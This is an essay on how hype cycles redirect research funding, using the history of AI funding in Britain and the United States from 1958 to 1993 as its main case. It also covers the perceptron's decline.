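# How technology hype cycles redirect research funding away from foundational work

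## Hype cycles, foundational research and how one can affect the other

A hype cycle is a rise in attention and expectations around a technology, often followed by disappointment. A hyped technology can still prove useful. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies around 2000, but the internet went on to do much of what its promoters had promised. While expectations are high, governments set up programmes, companies hire, and researchers move into the fashionable field or describe their existing work in its terms. Much of the new money goes to applications that seem achievable soon. Critics have long worried that this leaves the foundational research behind those applications underfunded. Whether they are right is hard to establish, partly because a boom can reduce foundational research's share of funding while increasing the amount it receives.

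### The Gartner curve

The term "hype cycle" comes from the consulting firm Gartner, whose analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first chart of one in 1995. The chart plots expectations against time, and Gartner divides the line into five phases:

- **Innovation Trigger:** a possible breakthrough draws publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
- **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** the publicity yields some success stories and many failures.
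- **Trough of Disillusionment:** trials fail to deliver, interest wanes, and some producers go under.
- **Slope of Enlightenment:** second- and third-generation products appear, and more companies pay for pilots.
- **Plateau of Productivity:** mainstream adoption takes off.

Fenn made the line by joining two older shapes, a bell curve for enthusiasm and an S-curve for the slow maturing of the technology.

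Gartner sells its hype cycle charts to companies that want to know when to buy a technology. Its analysts use their judgement, after much debate, to decide where each technology sits on the curve. The vertical axis shows expectations, not money, so the charts don't directly show research funding.

It is also doubtful that most technologies follow the cycle at all. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found that the data did not fit the firm's reports. In an essay quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough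 technologies pass through excitement and despondency to wide use. Many others reach wide use without these swings, and about six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never recover. These counts rely on Gartner's placements, which the management scholar Ethan Mollick described to the newspaper as "vibe-based data", so they are better evidence against a universal pattern than for any exact frequency.

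*Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares the hype around internet phone calls, gene therapy, and materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The patterns varied a lot, and how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted. This is plausible because a failed trial can end one project while belief in the whole field survives, or it can cause the field to collapse too.

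Some researchers have tried to put a theory under the curve. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, start from C(t), the total number of papers a field has published by time t, and assume that it follows the logistic curve that biologists use for a population with limited food:

C(t) = k / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here k is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. The number of new papers per year is the slope of this curve, which climbs to a peak at t₀ and then falls. They assume that patents depend on all the knowledge gathered so far, so the number of patents per year follows C itself after a delay. Adding yearly papers to yearly patents gives a peak, then a dip if the delay is long enough, then a plateau.

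Campani and Vaglio tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes, the glowing films in many phone screens. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the model requires, but the expected dip did not appear. Because papers and patents have no common unit, Campani and Vaglio also had to choose the relative heights of the curves, so the resemblance to Gartner's drawing does little to support the model. The model is more useful as a caution. In it, basic papers decline after the peak because the field has worked through its questions, without any shift in funding. A fall in basic publications after a boom is therefore weak evidence that the boom took money from basic research.

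### How a promise becomes a research agenda

Sociologists of science have worried more about how expectations affect the people who hold them than about the shape of the hype curve. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a laboratory tells a ministry that a new material will halve the cost of batteries. The ministry funds a programme and makes the promise a target with a deadline. The laboratory now has to report progress against that target, so it hires people who can meet it. Research into why the material behaves as it does has to wait unless it would help meet the target, even though nobody has decided against foundational work.

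Van Lente followed the process at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the international race to build high-definition television. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, helped establish this line of study. On this view, expectations are "performative", meaning that they draw in allies, assign roles, and tie the parties to shared obligations and agendas. In Nerlich's (2017) plainer terms, people who portray the future in a certain way set off actions now, such as investments, that help bring that future about. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that a venture depends most on promises before it reaches a market, when its usefulness is still unproven.

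This mechanism can also help foundational research. At AKZO, expectations shaped the project's agenda but also protected the project. A distant or vague enough promise can secure years of funding for open-ended work, because the sponsor has few ways to check whether it is being kept. The effect depends largely on what the funder requires and how soon.

Attention is also a poor guide to a technology's importance. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public and political discussion of automation. Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory machinery, arguably changed more but received far less attention. Funders who follow attention will tend to fund prominent technologies over less visible ones that may matter more.

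"Science Bubbles", a paper by the University of Copenhagen philosophers David Budtz Pedersen and Vincent Hendricks, extends the argument from single programmes to whole research systems. The university's summary, *Research funding has become prone to bubble formation* (2013), compares science bubbles to financial ones, which require speculators and too much money chasing too few assets. A science bubble likewise requires too much funding for too few topics, and researchers who all bet on the same fashionable approach to win some of it.

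Pedersen and Hendricks describe two ways sensible people could end up following hype. In pluralistic ignorance, each researcher and policymaker privately doubts a programme but believes everyone else is convinced, so together they support something few of them believe in. In what they call the lemming effect, researchers set aside what they know and copy those who went before, publishing in the same journals and applying for the same kinds of project. Universities strengthen both tendencies when they reward publishing on popular topics that bring in grants.

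They proposed cognitive neuroscience as a possible bubble. The field then had a billion-dollar American brain-mapping project and a 500-million-euro European one behind it. They pointed to the promises made for the field and to studies suggesting that many of its publications lacked the statistical power to support their findings. Hendricks warned that when such a bubble bursts, it "may" already have drained the research system of resources. The hedge matters because large sums for neuroscience, even badly spent ones, do not establish that another field received less. They described a plausible mechanism but did not measure any such loss.

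### What counts as foundational

Measuring a loss of foundational research requires a definition of it. Most official statistics follow the *Frascati Manual* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2015 edition defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done primarily to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but primarily for a specific practical aim. Experimental development, the third category, is systematic work that uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes.

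These definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which is a problem because statisticians will classify the same experiment differently if one laboratory runs it out of curiosity and another runs it for a client. The manual partly accounts for this with a category for "oriented" basic research, which funders support because they expect it to help with a broad class of future problems.

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the American political scientist Donald Stokes argued against placing research on a single line from basic to applied. He instead classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom to understand it, with no practical use in mind, while Thomas Edison developed electric lighting without seeking fundamental understanding. Louis Pasteur's work combined both aims, since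 he studied fermentation and spoilage to solve practical problems for brewers and winemakers, and in doing so helped to found microbiology. A funder who starts asking for useful results may thus be pushing researchers out of foundational work, or only from Bohr's kind of research to Pasteur's, and the budget can look the same in both cases.

"Foundational research" is a slightly wider term than the OECD's "basic research". It means work aimed at general understanding or general methods, with no product or deadline in mind, so it includes both a new way of training neural networks and a theory of why the training works. Long-horizon research is research whose results are expected many years after the money is spent, whatever its aim. Engineering fusion power stations, for example, is long-horizon but applied rather than foundational.

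Analysts can follow a shift in research through records of grants, talent and publications. Grant records show what a funder paid for, under the title the applicant chose. Counts of people show moves that grant records miss, such as when a professor leaves for a company and the university's research budget stays the same. Publications show what researchers actually worked on, but they appear after a delay and leave out work that companies keep secret.

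Publications also respond to the other two. Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, argue that academic papers are a kind of currency because they influence who gets funded and hired. They observe that the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, included hundreds of papers on new applications of generative AI. This shows how strongly a topic can attract researchers, but not what the same researchers would have written about otherwise.

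### Share, sum and the missing comparison

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the possible effects of a boom on research funding. A government spends 100 million a year on a field, 40 million on foundational research and 60 million on applied research. Five years after a boom begins, the annual budget is 300 million, with 60 million for foundational research and 240 million for applied research.

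Foundational work's share of funding has halved, from 40% to 20%, while the sum it receives has risen by half, from 40 million to 60 million. A critic and a minister could each quote one of these changes accurately and appear to contradict each other. The shift is relative; an absolute loss would require the sum to drop below 40 million or the number of people doing the work to fall. However, if the boom has pushed up salaries and equipment costs by half, 60 million buys only what 40 million used to.

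Neither figure is enough to tell whether the boom did any harm. Crowding out means that spending on one activity makes spending on another lower than it would otherwise have been. Measuring it directly would require comparing these five years with the same five years without a boom, which nobody can observe.

| If there had been no boom | Foundational research would have received | It actually received | Effect of the boom |
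|---|---|---|---|
| Budget stays at 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 gained |
| Budget grows to 150, same share | 60 | 60 | None |
| Budget grows to 200, same share | 80 | 60 | 20 crowded out |

All three rows are consistent with the same accounts. An absolute fall in foundational funding also doesn't show whether the boom diverted money from it. Suppose the funding fell to 30 million while the finance ministry was cutting all budgets. If it would have fallen to 25 million without the boom, then the boom made the loss 5 million smaller.

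Anyone who claims that a boom crowded out foundational research therefore needs to estimate how much funding that research would have received without the boom. Such estimates usually draw on the trend before the boom, a similar field that had no boom, and the funder's records, which sometimes show what the agency turned down and why. All of these can mislead, because booms tend to coincide with other changes. A new government may be cutting budgets for unrelated reasons, a court may be breaking up the monopoly that paid for a major laboratory, or a research programme may have stalled because the computers it needed did not exist yet.

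Relabelling, which means describing existing work in fashionable terms to win funds without changing its content, makes the figures even less reliable. Observers reported a good deal of it in nanotechnology after 2000. If 20 million of the 240 million for applied research went to old foundational projects with new titles, then foundational work actually received 80 million, and the crowding out in the table's last row disappears. Mislabelling can also hide a real loss, as when a funder files product development under "basic research".

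### Why companies leave foundational work to others

The source of funding also matters, because economists have long had reason to expect companies to spend too little on foundational research, even when there is no hype. Richard Nelson explained why in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). The results of basic research are unpredictable and often turn out to be useful in an industry far from the one that paid for it. Suppose a project costs 10 million and is worth 50 million to society, but the company can earn only 8 million from it. The company will sensibly refuse to fund it, even though its value to society is five times its cost.

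Kenneth Arrow generalised the point in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research is risky, and those who bear the risk cannot fully insure against it. Existing knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so charging for it excludes people who could have used it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents help much more with inventions than with general principles. Arrow concluded that a free market would underinvest in research, especially the most basic research.

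When companies supply most of a boom's money, foundational research's share of total spending will probably fall, even if no laboratory loses funding. It is more concerning when public agencies follow the companies, because they then pay for near-term work that businesses might have funded anyway instead of the work that businesses have least reason to fund.

Nelson made an exception for companies with many product lines, which have more reason to pay for basic research themselves because they are more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. If a boom enlarges such a company, its laboratories may do more foundational work for as long as the company keeps both the money and its range of products.

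## Government funding of AI in Britain and the United States, 1966–1993

By Nelson's reasoning, IBM should have been well suited to early AI research because it was large and sold many kinds of product. Its researchers helped launch the field in the mid-1950s. But the company's interest soon declined, and an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing. For the next three decades, AI research depended mainly on governments, especially one agency of the US Department of Defense.

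### ARPA's loosely directed grants

The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. In 1962 it opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who presented AI to the Pentagon as a key to better military command systems.

Licklider did not ask researchers to build such systems. A programme manager had to convince only the head of the office and the head of the agency before funding a whole team for several years, without peer review. Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. For ten to fifteen years, leading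 researchers there could work almost as if the military had no applications in mind. The promise of distant applications protected their open-ended work, much as expectations had protected the project at AKZO.

The arrangement also left the field vulnerable to losing its funding. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, notes that the main laboratories relied on a few sponsors, needed expensive computers and had produced little that companies wanted to buy. To keep their funding, they had to persuade those sponsors that spectacular success was close. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation. Forecasts like this helped to raise money, but sponsors could later check them against results.

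### Translation, military relevance and speech

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. In the mid-1960s, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate the field's progress. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding soon ended. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* puts spending up to the time of the report at about $20 million.

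The committee recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and advised funders not to judge that work by its immediate use in translation. The end of the translation projects therefore doesn't show how much funding foundational linguistics lost.

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military dominated university science. This concern, which had little to do with disappointment in AI, led Congress to pass the Mansfield Amendment in November 1969. The amendment barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". It was short-lived, but the National Research Council concludes that the amendment and the mood behind it had a lasting effect, leaving government research with shorter time horizons.

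The Pentagon's accounts seem to show a move away from basic research, though some of the change was probably relabelling. ARPA's computing office at first classified all its research as "6.1", the Pentagon's code for basic research. By the early 1970s more than half of its budget was in "6.2", or exploratory development, which also accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. Programme managers expected to satisfy Congress by rewriting project descriptions to stress applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. Some basic research also moved to the National Science Foundation, so cuts to the Pentagon's basic research budget did not always reduce the country's total.

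The demand for results had a clearer effect on speech recognition. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, started a five-year programme at $3 million a year, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a machine that could follow 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject.

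Five years later HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start. Some of DARPA's managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency dropped the five-year follow-on that Roberts had planned. Licklider believed the project had met its main objectives but lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device".

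Useful general methods nevertheless came out of this applied programme. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, tried to recognise speech using the probability that certain words follow one another, without rules of grammar. Their approach soon outperformed its rivals. The Bakers took it to IBM, which kept funding speech research after DARPA stopped, and in 1997 their own company released dictation software derived from the work. University teams lost their follow-on funding in the cancellation, but the research survived because IBM was willing to continue it.

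### The Lighthill report

British AI research depended on the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, and the field's leading centre was Edinburgh. By the early 1970s, Donald Michie's department there was quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and Edinburgh wanted the council to buy an expensive American machine. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) recounts that the council was also concerned that the field was not delivering what researchers had promised. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, for an independent view.

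Lighthill finished his survey in 1972, after about two months of reading and correspondence. The council published it the next year with comments from four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and the volume became famous as the *Lighthill Report*.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which meant machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to build models of the brain and nervous system that psychologists and biologists could check against experiments. He put category B between them, with the B standing for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing useful work, such as one that plays chess or stacks toy blocks.

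Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had clear aims and respectable achievements, though fewer than their practitioners had hoped. He thought bridge research deserved money mainly for what it could contribute to the other two, and that it was contributing little. His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has n options at each step and looks r steps ahead faces nʳ possible paths. With ten options, six steps give a million paths and twelve steps give a trillion, so faster computers soon stop helping. He argued that general-purpose programs had always disappointed, and that the programs that coped relied on a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem.

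Lighthill acknowledged one impressive counterexample. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program that could discuss blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English and rearrange them. Lighthill praised it warmly, but he thought its lessons mainly concerned human language and expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a wider world. He predicted that automation and brain modelling would separate over the next 25 years, each moving towards its own field of application, and that bridge research would lose prestige and then money.

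Lighthill described brain modelling as basic research and wanted it to continue, but he doubted that AI had a basic science of its own.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, centred his reply on this point. He kept the letter B but used it to mean "basic research", whose aim was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that this work had produced nearly all the field's new concepts, including programming languages used in the other two categories. Sutherland thought funding automation alone would be a disaster, because researchers who must automate a particular task rarely have time to develop general tools.

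John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, made the same argument in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The three categories, he wrote, left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and living brains. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so the requirement comes from the problem itself. He also rejected Lighthill's comparison with automatic landing systems, which had succeeded through conventional engineering. Those systems used radio signals and a clear, straight runway, but landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require the kind of perception that AI researchers were studying.

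McCarthy conceded that the field had been "only moderately successful" and that most of its practical contributions had been peripheral to its central ideas. He also complained that researchers often got a computer to do something new without explaining how it worked. His concession about practical contributions weakens Sutherland's argument from useful by-products, but not the argument that general principles are worth studying for their own sake. Lighthill was largely right about the importance of knowledge. By the 1980s AI textbooks treated it as one of the field's few firm results, and researchers were building an industry on it.

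The report's independence is doubtful. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew on Lighthill's papers and found that the council had steered Lighthill at the outset. Haigh goes further, saying the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he may have needed little steering. Michie had drawn a map of the field similar to Lighthill's for the council in the mid-1960s, with a question mark on the bridge between two larger areas.

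The cost of computers, the quarrels at Edinburgh and Lighthill's view of good science all contributed to the British cuts, which makes it difficult to treat them as a simple reaction to failed promises. The size of the cuts is also uncertain. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research "dried up quickly", but gives no figures. An overview accompanying an online edition of the Lighthill report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, but notes that research continued. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. After a review that same year, the government resumed large-scale support through its Alvey programme for computing.

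### The supposed American collapse of the 1970s

Many popular histories describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell after the field failed to meet expectations. According to these histories, Lighthill's criticisms reached the United States, and American funders followed Britain's example.

Some evidence supports the view that Lighthill's report influenced American funding. The Department of Defense set up a panel that included leading AI researchers to assess DARPA's programme, and the panel raised some of Lighthill's questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where a team had built a mobile robot called Shakey. But Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said of the report that "it didn't affect this country". The dates also make the report less likely to have been the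 main cause of the cuts. Haigh dates the law on military relevance to 1973, the year the report was published, but Congress had passed that law, the Mansfield Amendment, more than three years earlier.

The National Research Council states that the flow of DARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but that the agency increasingly demanded interim reports and tangible results. This is strong evidence against a general collapse in funding, although the Council relied largely on published histories and interviews and gave no yearly sums for the three universities. The same book reports that defence funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975 and that the computing office's basic research budgets declined in the 1970s. These findings can all be true if DARPA kept funding the same AI laboratories but increasingly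 for applied work, or for work that the laboratories now described as applied.

The people who ran the programme noticed a change. George Heilmeier, who came from industry to direct DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wanted more applications and more formal management. Licklider found his old office changed when he returned in 1974. Robert Kahn, who took over the office in 1979, recalled being told to apply a "forcing function" to AI so that it would produce something useful.

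Haigh tested the story of a collapse against membership figures. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership reflects interest rather than funding, since a student could join without a grant, but these figures are still hard to reconcile with a field in decline. Haigh suggests that the few laboratories that had enjoyed ARPA's informal contracts felt the slowdown most, and that their members later wrote the memoirs.

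### Expert systems and the Strategic Computing Program

Lighthill and the AI researchers came to agree that programs need detailed knowledge of their subject, and the next boom grew out of this idea. An expert system stores such knowledge as rules, typically of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". To build one, a programmer interviews a specialist, writes down candidate rules, runs them on test cases and corrects the ones that lead to mistakes.

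The method came from long-term research. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, a study of how to mechanise scientific reasoning, with an early grant from NASA. After almost ten years of work, the DENDRAL program could infer the structure of some molecules about as well as expert chemists. For a later program, MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, the Stanford group kept the rules separate from the software that reasoned with them. This meant they could remove the medical rules and sell or reuse the rest as a "shell" for other subjects.

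Businesses took notice when Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure its computers. The first version had 480 rules, and the company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups followed, including two from MIT that sold Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers favoured. Neural networks had little part in this, since AI departments had largely abandoned them after a dispute over an early version called the perceptron.

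Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that fear of Japan led to public funding for AI. After the Japanese government announced a "Fifth Generation" computing project, Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response. In 1983, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with plans to spend $1 billion over ten years.

Two of the agency's leaders disagreed about how to present the programme. Kahn wanted to build up general computing technology and let uses emerge. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought that Congress would never pay for anything so vague. An essay from the Good Science Project describes how Cooper had the proposal rebuilt around three military applications:

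- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, to advise pilots in flight
- an autonomous land vehicle for the Army
- a battle management system for the Navy

Kahn thought it foolish to specify applications for technology that did not yet exist, but he gave way.

The applications then shaped the research targets. DARPA asked for speech recognition of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place because officers and pilots would use it in those settings. This closely fits Van Lente's account of promises that become requirements. General research had some protection, however, because managers of the underlying computing projects did not report to the managers of the three applications, and DARPA tried to start the more basic projects early.

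About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, a departure from DARPA's earlier large AI programmes. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. McDonnell Aircraft and Lockheed received $8.8 million and $13.2 million respectively for the pilot's associate. They agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding to build a new fighter aircraft.

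The pilot's associate made progress. In a March 1988 demonstration, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan, though it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. The project's planners had expected faster computers to close that gap, but it ended in the early 1990s without reaching a working cockpit. DARPA had already abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987. The agency's leaders turned towards high-performance computing for tasks such as weather prediction, and federal budget cuts also reduced the programme.

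The commercial market for AI was failing at about the same time. Lisp machines lost out to cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems, whose founders had drawn on a separate DARPA programme in chip design. Expert systems cost more to maintain than buyers had expected. By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff maintaining its own, which few other companies could afford. Many systems stayed in use, but the industry built around them collapsed.

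Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had described almost exactly this outcome at a conference in 1984. He imagined the land vehicles failing, the start-ups closing and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people already called this prospect an "AI winter".

### The federal figures, 1984–1988

Spending during this boom is better documented than spending in the earlier decades. The National Research Council reproduces figures for all federal spending on AI research over five years. The table below gives them in millions of dollars, with Strategic Computing's spending calculated by subtraction.

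| Year | Basic research | Applied research outside Strategic Computing | Strategic Computing | Applied share, programme included | Applied share, programme excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 49 | 58% | 22% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 31 | 63 | 60% | 33% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 54.5 | 116 | 68% | 40% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 92 | 67% | 48% |
| 1988 | 86 | 73 | 115 | 69% | 46% |

Funding for basic research almost doubled, from $44.1 million to $86 million. Applied research funding, including the programme, tripled from $61.5 million to $188 million. Basic research therefore received a smaller share of the money during the boom years, even though its funding grew. US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the period, so basic research gained roughly 70% in real terms. Nearly all of the increase came by 1986, and over the next two years the basic budget grew more slowly than prices.

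Strategic Computing accounted for only part of the shift. Between 1984 and 1988, annual spending on the programme rose by $66 million, while other applied spending rose by $60.5 million, from $12.5 million to $73 million. The applied share of the budget outside the programme rose from 22% to 46%.

The level of the applied share is much less certain than its direction. DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, although the programme's goals required fundamental advances and it also aimed to support graduate students. If half the programme's money went to basic research every year, the applied share was far below the official figures but still rose clearly, from 35% in 1984 to 48% in 1988. The rise disappears only if the programme became more basic over time. If none of its work was basic in 1984 but a quarter was in 1988, the applied share stayed at about 58%. Excluding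 the programme doesn't solve the problem, because that also excludes any basic research it funded.

The sources of basic research funding also changed, which the total does not show. DARPA's basic AI budget rose from $21.6 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell to $36 million in 1988. Agencies outside the Department of Defense increased their basic AI funding by $8.5 million that year, slightly more than DARPA's cut. From 1984 to 1988, the department's share of basic AI funding fell from 73% to 59%. Researchers who could turn to several sponsors were better protected than those who relied on DARPA.

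Whether the applied boom crowded out basic research depends on what Congress would have funded otherwise. Kahn had taken over DARPA's computing office to restore basic research budgets after their decline in the 1970s, and Strategic Computing was part of his plan. If Cooper was right that politicians would pay only for recognisable military systems, the three applications may have brought in money for basic research that would not otherwise have come. This is harder to judge because the Reagan administration was raising defence spending generally in the first half of the decade. The series starts in 1984, too late to show the trend before the boom.

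### Basic research after 1988

The series also stops just as the boom was ending. The closest later figure in the National Research Council's history is DARPA's budget for information sciences, which fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. That budget covered software and microelectronics as well as the agency's basic AI research, so the cut to AI could have been larger or smaller. In 1995 alone, DARPA put roughly $60 million into an applied programme for intelligent systems and software. DARPA's basic funding appears to have fallen in absolute terms, but disappointment with AI seems unlikely to be the only cause, because the Cold War had ended by then and the whole defence budget was shrinking.

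Other evidence is consistent with a lean decade. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that AI grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to its lowest point around 1999. He found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. The losses fell mainly on people early in their careers, so a count of professors would miss them.

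During the boom, almost any software that applied written rules could pass for an expert system. In the 1990s, companies sold the same idea as "business logic", and some corporate AI groups carried on under other names. Counts of projects that use the term "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerate both the boom and the decline that followed.

The bust may even have helped some foundational work. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent the mid-1980s developing Bayesian networks. These represent uncertain beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. He published his main book on them in 1988, so the collapse did not produce the idea. But Haigh argues that the loss of faith in rule-based AI made room for new approaches, and within a few years many leading researchers had adopted probabilistic methods.

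## Neural networks in the years when few funders wanted them, 1969–2012

Unlike expert systems, which relied on rules written by people, neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. They are the basis of nearly all modern AI, but most American funders preferred other approaches from the late 1960s until the mid-1980s, and the method fell out of favour again in the 1990s. Researchers often cite this history as an example of good ideas losing funding because they were unfashionable. However, neural networks might not have advanced much faster with any amount of funding, because computers were too slow and there was too little data to learn from.

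### The perceptron and XOR

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced its support for the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt was developing at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Simulated on an IBM computer, it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. In an early example of hype about neural networks, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their existence.

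The machine that Rosenblatt's team built had 400 input units, 512 intermediate "association" units and eight output units. Each output unit multiplied the signals it received by weights, added the results and switched on if the sum exceeded a threshold. Only these weights could change, and the machine adjusted them after a wrong answer. Rosenblatt correctly claimed that this procedure would find a set of weights that worked in a finite number of steps whenever one existed.

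For some tasks, no correct set exists. The simplest example is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs feed straight into an output unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The unit then has to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0: w₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

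Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Suppose the direct connections have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5. A single active input then gives a sum of 1, so the output switches on. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off.

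In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked what a perceptron could do if each of its association units saw only a small part of the image. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, a task called parity, only if at least one association unit sees every point. To decide whether a shape is all in one piece, the units need to see more points as the image grows. Ordinary computer programs do both tasks easily. Popular histories often say that the book ended the field by proving that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, the two-input case of parity. XOR alone was no great obstacle, because one of Rosenblatt's association units could serve as the extra unit it requires.

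These proofs covered machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. For machines with several layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

### How the book came to stand for the end of the approach

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that the field was in trouble before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Rosenblatt himself had published a long list of the perceptron's problems in 1962. He and his rivals knew that extra layers would make the machines more capable, but nobody had a good way to train machines that had them.

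Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford ran into this difficulty and turned to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone systems, where its methods worked well. The Stanford Research Institute's money for neural networks ran out in 1966. Its team then spent up to two years persuading ARPA to fund the robot Shakey, a project in symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols by rules.

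By 1969 few people were left to answer Minsky and Papert. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, pointed out that humans, like perceptrons, cannot see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even. He complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the perceptron, a "temporary handhold", as the final design. Widrow thought their results were largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had built.

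Papert later wrote that part of his and Minsky's motive was that "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on misleading attempts to apply neural networks. Readers then extended their result about single-layer networks to neural networks as a whole. In Social Studies of Science, Olazaran argues that this reading took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, and that it helped justify that field's claim on resources.

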